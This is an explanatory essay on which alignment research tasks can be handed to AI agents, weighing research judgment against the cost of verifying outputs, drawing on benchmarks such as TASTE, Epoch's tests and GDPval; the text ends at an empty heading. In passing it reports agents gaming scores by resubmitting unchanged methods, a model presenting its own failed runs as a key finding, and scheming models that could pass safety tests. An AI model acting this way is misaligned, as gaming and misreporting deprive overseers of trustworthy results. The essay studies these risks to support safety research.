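# Verification cost versus judgment in deciding which research tasks to hand to AI

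## Handing research to AI, and two ways to sort the tasks

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to find out when they don't. Much of their work deals with faults that are easy to recognise. A chatbot may abandon a true answer because the user disagrees (sycophancy), state something it knows is false when under pressure (deception), or obey an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a web page (prompt injection). Researchers build tests for these faults and try out training methods that reduce them. They also study how people could detect scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden goal, in future systems more capable than their supervisors. Safety research is a broader term that also covers methods for monitoring and containing AI systems that may not be aligned.

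Developers have begun to hand parts of this work to research agents, which are AI models that plan and carry out research steps such as writing code, running experiments and reporting results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes one setup. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to train one fault out of a small language model. The agent read a survey of earlier methods and a leaderboard of what had worked so far, searched the web, ranked a few ideas and wrote a short paper on the one it ranked highest before seeing any results. A monitor, also an AI model, checked the code for rule-breaking. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and a separate program ran the tests and returned a score. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained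 model and a perfect result that the method closed. The agent then started again with a new idea, continuing for up to 48 hours while four others worked on the same fault and shared their findings. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the project paid its human researchers $150 an hour. People chose the faults, validated the tests and wrote the rules.

So people did the beginning of the research project, and the agents did the middle. A project starts when someone chooses a question, such as whether a model deceives its users. Researchers then have to make the question precise, because "deceive" could cover a flat lie, a misleading truth or a confident guess, and they have to choose which to test. Next they design experiments, run them and interpret the results, for example by working out whether the model became more honest or learned to recognise the test. Last, they combine many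 results into a broader conclusion, such as whether a model is safe to release. Real projects constantly loop back through these stages. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, the alignment researcher David Africa (2026) groups the work similarly. His groups run from specified execution, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model, through open-ended technical work and then turning a vague concern into a precise question, to strategic judgment, which includes weighing scattered evidence about how far to trust a model.

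### Training from a score

A language model first learns by predicting text. Developers then improve it with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. The model attempts the same task many times, and because it picks its words partly at random, the attempts differ. A scorer gives each attempt a number, say 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that the choices made in high-scoring attempts become more likely and those made in low-scoring attempts less likely. If $x$ is the task, $y$ an attempt and $R(x,y)$ its score, training raises the average of $R(x,y)$ over the model's attempts. Nobody has to write down how to solve the task, but someone has to supply a way to compute $R$ that takes little enough time and effort to score a very large number of attempts.

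*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reports that by October 2025 developers were training all major general-purpose models this way, and that progress was greatest on complex problems whose answers are easy to verify. The method's weakness is that it rewards whatever raises $R$, including tricks that its designers never wanted. A model could learn to get round a safety restriction if doing so earned a higher score. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports this worry from inside the leading companies.

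A score can also guide an agent after training. The agents that Chen and colleagues ran kept notes on what had scored well and used them to choose the next experiment, without changing their own parameters between attempts. The same weakness appeared in these agents. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and discarded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. In some of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might give it a better score.

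### Why safety researchers want to delegate

The usual argument for handing research to AI is speed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems help build more capable ones. In the other, AI systems that people can use safely help improve methods for keeping later systems safe. If AI labour drives the first loop while the second depends on a few slow humans, the humans will probably run out of time. Slowing AI development would help, and Carlsmith wants that too, but he doubts the world will manage a long pause.

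There is now some evidence that the first loop is under way. Claude led about 0% of the work of building a new model at Anthropic at the start of 2026 and 26% by August, according to a company policy head quoted in Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's benchmark scores had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Luisa Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that this figure covers the kinds of task that are easy to measure. It may not apply to the rest of the work. She also writes that faster development affects safety, because each generation leaves less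 time to verify a new model before it starts helping to build the next.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, raised the same concern in a letter to the prime minister on 30 November 2026. AISI wrote that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques to be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It also wrote that once companies delegate so much work that AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, they will have to delegate the checking to other AI systems. Errors missed at that point can affect later generations of models, according to Inc. Russia's summary.

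*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by four AISI researchers (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), sketches what full delegation might look like. Developers first build agents that can do experimental alignment work and confirm that these agents are not scheming. The agents then help to gather evidence about whether the next generation is safe. If it seems to be, that generation joins the workforce and helps to assess its own successor. Early on, agents optimise scores and generate tests while people set the direction and draw the overall conclusions. Later, the agents propose the directions and draw more of the conclusions, and people become more like a funding body reading reports from its grant holders. If one generation is wrongly judged safe, an unsafe model can therefore end up helping to assess the next.

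### A faster program and a safety summary

Nobody proposes to hand all research to AI at once, so anyone who plans to hand it over needs a way to decide which tasks go first. Two tasks show why it matters which method they use.

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so the comparisons between models and with the human are more informative than the number 52. Finding such speedups takes ingenuity, because someone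 has to work out where the program loses time and invent a different way to do the same calculation. Checking the result takes a timer and a set of correctness tests, which a person could run without understanding the new code.

Now suppose an AI is given a folder of finished experiments on a new model and asked to summarize whether they show the model to be safe. The summary is a safety assessment, which is an overall estimate, built from many pieces of evidence, of how likely an AI system is to be dangerous. Writing it takes judgment, although it looks like routine office work. No simple measurement can check the estimate. Releasing a powerful model to see whether it does harm would test it directly, but would also run the risk that the assessment is supposed to rule out. Each experiment therefore measures a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the property people care about,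 and whoever writes the summary has to decide how much evidence each proxy provides and to what extent the experiments share the same weaknesses.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a model is not scheming. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a safe model would always produce the reassuring result and a scheming model would produce it half the time. If the ten results are independent, a scheming model has a probability of $1/2^{10}$, or about one in a thousand, of passing all ten tests. But suppose the papers all rest on one theory of how models behave, there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and a scheming model would pass every test if it were. The probability becomes $0.1 + 0.9/1024$, or about one in ten. Even if every paper reports its own experiment correctly, a summary that treats the results as independent would understate this probability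 by a factor of about a hundred. To catch the error, a reviewer has to notice a shared assumption that nobody writing a single paper had reason to discuss at length.

Real assessments have run into similar trouble. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic's next report, in August, said that its models had not reached the company's own warning line for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the line. Experts at both organizations had spent weeks on much the same material,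 and METR had far more access than outsiders normally get. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the evidence that Anthropic kept out of the public version as open to several plausible interpretations.

### The question

People who plan to delegate safety research usually sort tasks by judgment, or research taste, which is the ability to choose well among problems, experiments and interpretations when no rule gives the answer. On this view, AI first takes over the tasks that need little judgment, and people keep the rest. *When AI builds itself* describes the present division of work at Anthropic in roughly these terms. The rival approach sorts tasks by verification cost, which is the time, money, expertise, delay and danger involved in reaching a stated level of confidence that an output is good. Carlsmith leans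 this way when he says he is most optimistic about automating the alignment research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal proof.

Sorting tasks by judgment and sorting them by ease of verification often give the same answer. Running a standard test needs little judgment and is easy to check, while setting the agenda for a whole field needs a great deal of judgment and is very hard to check. Africa's categories run roughly from least judgment to most, yet he puts easy verification first in his list of the properties that determine how fast AI automates a task. Cases where the two sortings disagree are more informative. The faster program is one, because it demands real invention but anyone can check it. The safety summary is a less clear counterexample to sorting by judgment. It looks routine, but a defender of that sorting can fairly reply that weighing evidence always took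 judgment, and Africa does put it in his last category. So these two examples alone don't settle whether judgment or ease of verification better predicts whether people can hand a task to AI and get good results.

The answer depends on what "can hand over" means, and people use "can be automated" for three different claims.

One claim is that developers can train an AI to do the task. This requires a training signal, which can be a score for the task itself or for a related task from which the skill carries over. For Carlsmith, a core reason evaluation matters is that developers can train directly on whatever they can evaluate. Current models can be bad at a trainable task because nobody has yet collected the data or done the tedious work of setting up the training.

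Another claim, about performance, is that AI does the task well now. This can be true even if no one can tell. For example, a model might write an excellent safety assessment that its readers could not distinguish from a persuasive bad one. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* also separates whether models can do the necessary thinking from how anyone would measure the quality of the result.

The most demanding claim is that people can safely rely on the result. To justify relying on it, they can check the output or have good grounds to trust whatever produced it, as a reader may trust a physics textbook because of who wrote it. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers leaving virtually all safety work to AI systems, which would require that the systems not be scheming as well as that they be competent at the key tasks. Chen and colleagues faced a small version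 of this problem. A high score on the tests that their agents were optimising might have meant only that the agents had learned those tests, so the researchers also ran a test that no agent had seen, and then an open-ended audit in which another AI model probed the trained models over several turns of conversation. The improvement held up for most of the faults.

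## Judgment as the thing AI lacks

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic describe much the same gap in their agents' abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents, working alone, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. But OpenAI's researchers said the main ideas behind its newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, still came mostly from people, and those working on safety said all of them did. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that staff also thought they were better than the agents at picking promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One staff member was not at all sure this advantage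 would last.

The best argument for keeping such choices with people is that a project with a poor direction wastes effort even if it is run well. Agents make the choice of direction matter more because, once an experiment takes almost no human time, people can think of far more experiments than they have the computing power to run. Anthropic's employees, working with its models, have already produced many more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Africa concludes that funders should stop paying for the capacity to implement things and instead invest heavily in researchers with good taste.

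Anthropic also replies that most progress in AI is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, while ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart. Fast agents with mediocre taste could make a lot of progress this way. Safety research may not work the same way. Everyone notices when a training run crashes, but a model that hides its goals may cause no visible failure, so somebody has to decide where to look.

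### Large choices and small ones

Research taste includes strategic taste, which is skill at choosing a problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is skill at choosing how to attack it. A researcher uses strategic taste to decide that detecting deception matters more this year than reducing sycophancy. Noticing that a new lie detector reacts mainly to long answers, and changing the next experiment to test this, takes tactical taste. Both save computing time, since a researcher who chooses well learns more from each experiment. Researchers often learn within hours whether a tactical choice was good, but it can take years to find out for a strategic one.

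Africa's March 2026 forecasts also progress from small decisions to large ones. He expected AI to take over nearly all specified execution in alignment research within 6 to 12 months. This includes implementing a method from a paper, or training a sparse autoencoder (a tool that separates a model's internal activity into more interpretable parts) with settings someone else has chosen. He gave no date for open-ended technical work, such as designing a new test for sycophancy or working out what one of those parts represents, but he saw scores rising and no barrier to further progress.

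He was much more cautious about formalization, his name for turning a vague concern into a precise question. An AI can suggest twenty definitions of deception, but someone still has to see which one captures the danger. He expected AI to help with this by a factor of about two, with no larger jump within 18 months. He also thought most of the research agendas he was considering were stuck at this step, since three of the five had not found the right precise questions. He suspected that strategic judgment, including decisions about what the field should work on, would be the last thing AI took over.

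Africa acknowledges that the evidence for the cautious half of this forecast is weak. He calls the quantitative evidence on formalization "thin" and asks readers to point him to good benchmarks. For strategic judgment, he relies largely on the fact that nobody has yet claimed to automate it. He also allows that taste may be something a machine can search for, even if people experience it as an intuitive leap.

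He gives judgment less weight in explaining the forecasts than the categories suggest. His list of what determines the speed of automation includes how easy a task is to verify, how well specified it is, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists and how many fields the task combines, but not how much judgment it takes. The biggest single boost he can imagine for formalization and strategic judgment is better ways to check claims about alignment. He thinks formalization would become more like ordinary open-ended technical work if tools could quickly turn a definition into testable predictions. So someone could accept his whole ordering and still think that verification explains much of it.

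### Agents with a whole project

If agents lack judgment, they should do badly at running a research project from start to finish. To test this, a team centred on Princeton University asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers for their main research questions. The team then gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, graphics processors, web access and $3,000 to spend on calls to AI models. The same researchers reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. One agent's paper got 2 out of 6 and the other got 1, both rejections, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

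According to the team's account, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, then dropped them after looking at low-quality or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both agents stopped with more than half the money unspent. They also had AI reviewers criticise their drafts. These reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

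This last result suggests that checking is not the whole difficulty, because the agents had a reasonably good critic available throughout and failed to make good use of its criticism. Still, there were only two papers, and the reviewers, who included Africa, knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also ignored explicit limits on paper length, which is a failure to follow instructions and has little to do with taste.

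Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran a test closer to ordinary employment. In October it gave six models 11 of its own tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch marked each result against the requirements it would apply to an employee, so a score of 100% would mean it could hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involved judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

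Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

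A gap of 17 points between two models with nearly equal benchmark scores supports the idea that real work needs something that benchmarks miss, but it doesn't show that models will keep lacking it. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in about a month. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Some failures that look like poor judgment are also easy to catch. Anyone who opened the empty answers in GPT-6 Astra's experiment could have found the mistake in minutes.

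OpenAI's breakdown by type of task fits the judgment view less well. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the software that serves models to users. They succeeded on 58% of analytical tasks but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Analysing results usually takes more research taste than writing server software, so if judgment were what agents lacked, they should have done worse at analysis. The mix of tasks may explain some of this, because researchers may keep the harder analyses for themselves. Failures may also be easier to spot in software than in analysis. TechRadar reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

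### Choosing the next step

A failed project contains hundreds of decisions, so it is hard to tell which of them went wrong. Anthropic has tested single decisions, using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the researcher's step or the tested model's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026.

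This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had gone astray. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was strong, and the models won only about 20% of those. If researchers go astray at a fraction $p$ of their decisions, and both win rates apply to Mythos Preview, it would win $0.64p + 0.20(1-p)$ of the time overall. That reaches one half when $p$ is about 0.68, so researchers would have to choose badly at about two-thirds of their decisions for the model to match them.

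The judge's hindsight probably inflated all the scores. The judge had information showing that the researcher's step led to a detour, but none about where the model's suggestion would have led, because nobody had followed it. A suggestion could therefore look better merely by being different. Hindsight is less likely to explain the rise from 51% to 64%, since every model was tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge. Some of that rise might come from newer models reasoning more like the judge, which is also a Claude model, or from sampling error, which is about 8 points either way for each percentage with 129 moments. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

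Anthropic treats the result as an early sign that research taste may be another capability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, like explaining why a joke is funny. However, the test covers only tactical taste, because someone had already decided that each problem was worth investigating.

### Choosing between proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a larger decision, that of choosing the better of two proposed safety research projects. The team began with 93 proposals that experienced researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have prompted them. The team edited these questions and added some of its own, and the model then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 of them. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal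 received scores from four of them, first working alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the right answer. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. To estimate how well a human expert would do, they compared these answers with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Agreement was 77% overall and 83% on the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

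The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so almost all the models did about as well as chance. The ranking also looks odd. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%, while Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest models on general agent benchmarks when it came out in July 2026, scored 51%.

Part of the shortfall has little to do with taste. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to favour the one that answered it more closely, although they had been told to ignore this. Fable 5 got 69% of the other 74 pairs right, which implies that it got only about 4 of these 18 right, far worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Extra thinking also helped Fable 5, whose accuracy rose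 from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

Before discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed with those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, overall agreement was 49%. It reached 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the person stating the preference was strongly confident. Also requiring a two-point difference in scores raised agreement to about 80%. The benchmark therefore consists of choices that somebody found easy, whereas much of a research leader's job consists of harder ones.

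Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed. In 37% of cases, someone had misread the proposal or didn't know of earlier work, or the text or the task was unclear. In 23%, the researchers disagreed about what would happen, for example how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. An experiment might settle a disagreement about what will happen, but not one about how much novelty is worth.

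### Weak judgment or a weak answer key

Nobody has carried out the proposals in the benchmark, so nobody knows which of each pair was really better. A model can lose points by choosing badly, or by choosing well when the researcher who set the answer chose badly. A simple model helps to separate the two. Suppose that one proposal in each pair is truly better and that every researcher picks it with probability $q$, making mistakes independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

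$$\text{agreement} = q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

Agreement of 77% gives $q \approx 0.87$. About 13% of the benchmark's answers would then be wrong, so a perfect judge would score 87%. With the researchers' original 53% agreement, $q$ is only about 0.62, and a perfect judge would score 62%. With answers that noisy, an excellent model and a mediocre one would score almost the same, which is why Baig and colleagues put so much effort into filtering.

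Random mistakes in the filtered answers don't explain the gap between the models and the researchers, though. If Fable 5 picks the better proposal with probability $m$, it matches the answer key with probability $0.87m + 0.13(1-m)$. A score of 60% then means $m$ is about 0.64. The true gap between Fable 5 and the researchers would be about 23 points, more than the 17 points in the raw scores.

The ten researchers came from a training programme and a research centre, and may have picked up similar ideas about which topics matter, including mistaken ones. If they all overrate the same fashionable technique, they will agree for reasons unconnected with merit, and a model that rates the technique correctly will lose points. One researcher also set the answers for 38 of the 92 pairs, so that part of the test measures how well a model predicts one person's taste. The scores alone can't show how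 much of the researchers' agreement comes from insight and how much from shared habit. A low score on TASTE is good evidence that a model can't yet predict what experienced researchers will prefer, but weaker evidence that the model's own preferences would lead to worse research.

Models have clearly improved on Anthropic's next-step test, which has a better answer key than TASTE because the judge could see what happened after the researcher's choice. TASTE shows no such trend across models released between October 2025 and July 2026. These results do not establish that judgment improves wherever it can be measured properly, because the two tests also differ in the size of the decision. Models may be getting better at tactical choices while remaining poor at strategic ones, or they may be getting better at both, with TASTE too small and noisy to show it.

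A fairer comparison would test strategic choices against what later happened. Baig and colleagues note that some researchers have tried this with citation counts, publication decisions or experimental results. Citation counts are easy to collect, but they partly measure popularity, and a paper can attract citations because it is easy to build on.

The direct method for TASTE would be to carry out the proposals. Baig and colleagues told the researchers to imagine projects in which two fellows work for four months with a computing budget of $15,000 a month each. Running all 50 proposals in the benchmark this way would take about 33 years of human work and $6 million of computing. The results would show which projects had worked, but people could still disagree about which had been worth doing.

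## What verification cost measures

Asking two more researchers for their opinion of the 50 proposals would take an afternoon but would be much less reliable than carrying the proposals out. Both are ways to check a choice between proposals, so the verification cost of that choice depends on how confident someone needs to be.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models how the cost rises with confidence. Suppose an AI's draft contains an error with probability $q$, and a person reading it takes $\kappa$ minutes on average to find an error that is there. Lijo borrows an assumption from the mathematics of searching for hidden objects, which is that an error survives $V$ minutes of checking with probability $e^{-V/\kappa}$. The probability that the draft had an error and the reader missed it is then

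$$\varepsilon = q\,e^{-V/\kappa}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \kappa \ln(q/\varepsilon).$$

If 30% of drafts contain an error and $\kappa$ is 5 minutes, reducing $\varepsilon$ to 1% takes about 17 minutes, and each further tenfold reduction takes another 11.5 minutes. These times are optimistic because, in the model, a reader who keeps looking eventually finds any error. In practice, a reader who doesn't know enough to recognise an error could keep looking and never find it.

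The confidence a reader needs depends on the harm a missed error would do. In Lijo's model, someone who minimises total time, including the time people later spend undoing missed errors, checks until $\varepsilon$ falls to $\kappa/(c-R)$. Here $c$ is the time later lost to a missed error and $R$ is the time it takes to fix an error the reader finds. If $c$ is ten hours and $R$ is ten minutes, the threshold is about 0.85%. It doesn't depend on the AI's own error rate, so a more reliable AI saves checking time without reducing the number of errors that get through, until its error rate drops below 0.85% and checking stops being worthwhile.

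### The parts of the cost

The most obvious part of verification cost is skilled labour. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a team at OpenAI asked professionals from 44 occupations to compare AI-made work with work by other professionals. Across 220 tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess an AI's attempt at it.

In safety research, the right expert may also be hard to find. Suppose an agent reports that it has found the part of a model that represents an intention to deceive. To check this, an interpretability researcher has to think of other things the part might respond to, such as fiction or negation, and design experiments that distinguish them from an intention to deceive. Few people can do this, and they have their own research to do. *Benchmarking real work* suggests saving expert time when testing agents by having software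 engineers grade an agent on a task they have just finished themselves. This helps less with delegated research than with building a benchmark, since people usually delegate a task to avoid doing it.

Some checks need a lot of computing. A training method may make a small model more honest, but that doesn't prove it will work on a large model, and testing that directly means training a large model. Chen and colleagues' agents could test an idea in half an hour because the model they were training was small. Some mathematical results are much easier to check than to produce. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, points out that proving a large number prime takes a lot of computation but can produce a certificate that another computer verifies quickly. Some optimisation problems also come with certificates, so a phone could check a solution that took a powerful machine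 to find.

Cook also notes that it is usually easier to show that something exists than that it doesn't. Safety researchers often want to show that something doesn't exist, such as a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Although one example of the misbehaviour would settle the question, researchers who fail to find one after a thousand attempts still don't know whether they looked in the right places.

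Delay is different because money does little to reduce it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test. An agent's forecast of how the next model will score on a test can be checked when that model comes out, but its claim that a research agenda rests on a sound idea may still be in dispute years later. In the meantime, people must either wait or build on work they haven't checked.

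Some errors remain even after checking. Lijo measured how many in an experiment where Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs, some containing one deliberately planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up nine lines in the companies' accounts. It caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. In a second experiment, Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of the drafts were wrong when the true figure was 30%. It then made about seven fewer lookups per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, whereas a reviewer that knew the true rate let none through. These are small experiments on one model, and looking up every line of a safety argument is rarely possible. Still, they show why checking time alone is a poor measure of verification cost. The misinformed reviewer was much faster because it checked less.

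### When the decisive test is dangerous

For some tasks, the most informative check could cause the harm people want to avoid. Charlie Griffin of AISI calls these tasks "unsafe to verify" in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). A doctor could find out whether a drug works by giving it to patients, but if the drug is poisonous, they die before anyone learns from the result. Testing the drug on cells in a dish is safe but gives weaker evidence about patients. Most research involves a compromise between direct evidence and safe evidence. Griffin argues that the compromises available in alignment research may be worse than those in capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more able.

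Suppose a developer wants an AI that makes money. The developer could reward the AI for increasing the value of a pretend trading account, which risks nothing but may encourage strategies that fail in real markets. Using a real account gives more direct evidence but can lose real money. Rewarding the AI for raising a company's value by any legal means is even more direct, but adds legal risk to the financial risk. The risk rises gradually from the first method to the last, and even a reckless company could probably survive a few rounds of the last one and learn something from each.

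Vague tasks can get feedback this way too. A document about company culture is hard to grade, but a firm can see whether its profits rise. Ideas for improving AI are also hard to judge, but good ones eventually raise benchmark scores. The feedback may be slow and infrequent, but collecting it is fairly safe. Griffin claims only that measuring progress in capabilities research needn't be dangerous, though the research itself may produce a dangerous system.

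In alignment, people most want to know whether a system much more capable than its supervisors would turn against them when it could succeed. As with the safety summary, nobody can safely find out by releasing the system, and the safer substitutes are also suspect. Agents rewarded for research that human reviewers approve of will learn to produce research that looks good, whether or not it is. Researchers can test weaker models, or test strong models where they can't do damage, but then they have to judge how far the results apply to a stronger model with real opportunities to do harm.

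Much alignment research avoids this problem. For example, measuring sycophancy in a small model is safe and fairly direct. Griffin worries about how much such work teaches us about superhuman systems, which he says also depends on how gradually AI improves. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, tests on one should be a reasonable guide to the next, and any failures they miss should be small enough to survive. One reader replied that progress has so far been fast but continuous. That is reassuring about existing models, but a smooth rise in average ability could still hide a sudden change in a specific ability, such as recognising a test.

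Carlsmith worried that slow human labour would leave safety research behind. Griffin's argument implies that safety research could fall behind even with AI labour, and even if alignment is solvable, because agents working on capabilities can learn from real outcomes and agents working on alignment may not be able to. More reviewers and computers would help only if someone could use them to design a test that is both safe and informative.

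### Checks for training and checks for one result

A check that is affordable once may be far too expensive to use for training a model. The expert reviews that Patwardhan and colleagues studied cost about $86 each, compared with $361 for doing the task. Someone who needs a single spreadsheet might pay $86 to have it checked. Scoring 10,000 attempts the same way would cost about $860,000 and take about 18,000 hours of expert time. A program that took one second per attempt would score them all in under three hours.

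Training also needs a check that is harder to fool. Suppose a check wrongly passes 1% of bad outputs. That is a small risk for someone accepting one result. But in a training run with 10,000 mostly bad attempts, about a hundred bad ones are rewarded. If many of them used the same trick, training makes that trick more common, and the share of bad outputs that pass rises.

Wei's "verifier's law" concerns this first use. It holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify in this sense: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes a few seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check closely tracks the solution's real quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of just passing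 or failing them.

His example is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven smaller hexagons of equal size. A computer can check any arrangement almost instantly and determine which of two valid arrangements needs the smaller outer hexagon. Google's AI system AlphaEvolve works on problems like this by proposing solutions, scoring them and building on the best.

Most properties on the list correspond to parts of verification cost. Quick checks that can run in parallel reduce labour, computing and delay, while agreement and accuracy reduce the errors left over. The ability to rank solutions has little to do with cost, but it matters in training because a model learns almost nothing when all its attempts score zero. The list omits danger, probably because a bad solution to a problem like packing hexagons hurts nobody. A person deciding whether to accept one result can do without several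 of these properties. A mathematician might happily spend a week checking an important proof, but a check that slow would be useless for training.

As evidence, Wei observes that AI has solved most benchmarks so far, and that most of them are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as he also says, a hard-to-verify benchmark would be unlikely to become popular. It also lacks a comparison with hard-to-verify tasks that developers tried just as hard to train AI to do. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR’s time horizon* more directly tested explanations for why agents do well on some tasks and badly on others. It used METR's records of agents at work and found little or no support for any of the explanations. Its author attributes this mainly to the data and the method, but became somewhat more doubtful that simple, measurable properties of tasks can explain the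 pattern.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly writes that AI improves quickly at tasks people can verify, while other skills have to come from imitation or from training on something else that happens to carry over. High verification cost therefore makes it harder to train AI directly on a task, but AI may still improve at it.

People can also lower the cost of checking by doing some work in advance. An answer key lets anyone mark a competition mathematics problem, and a good set of tests lets people check a program without reading every line. If the preparation costs $F$ and each of $n$ checks costs $v$, the average cost per check is $F/n + v$. An expensive test can therefore be worth building for training, which uses it many times, but not for checking a single result.

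In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) suggests asking an AI for both an answer and a way to verify it, as programmers already do when they ask for a program and its tests. This approach is only as reliable as the tests. Cunningham considers it easy to verify that code passes a specific test, but hard to verify that it does everything its specification requires.

The ability of current models can also affect how verifiable a task seems. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes asking 12 models from a three-year period to reproduce the same piece of research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a check would have had nothing to grade. Someone who had seen only those attempts might have concluded that nobody could verify the task, when the problem was that the models were bad at it.

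### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

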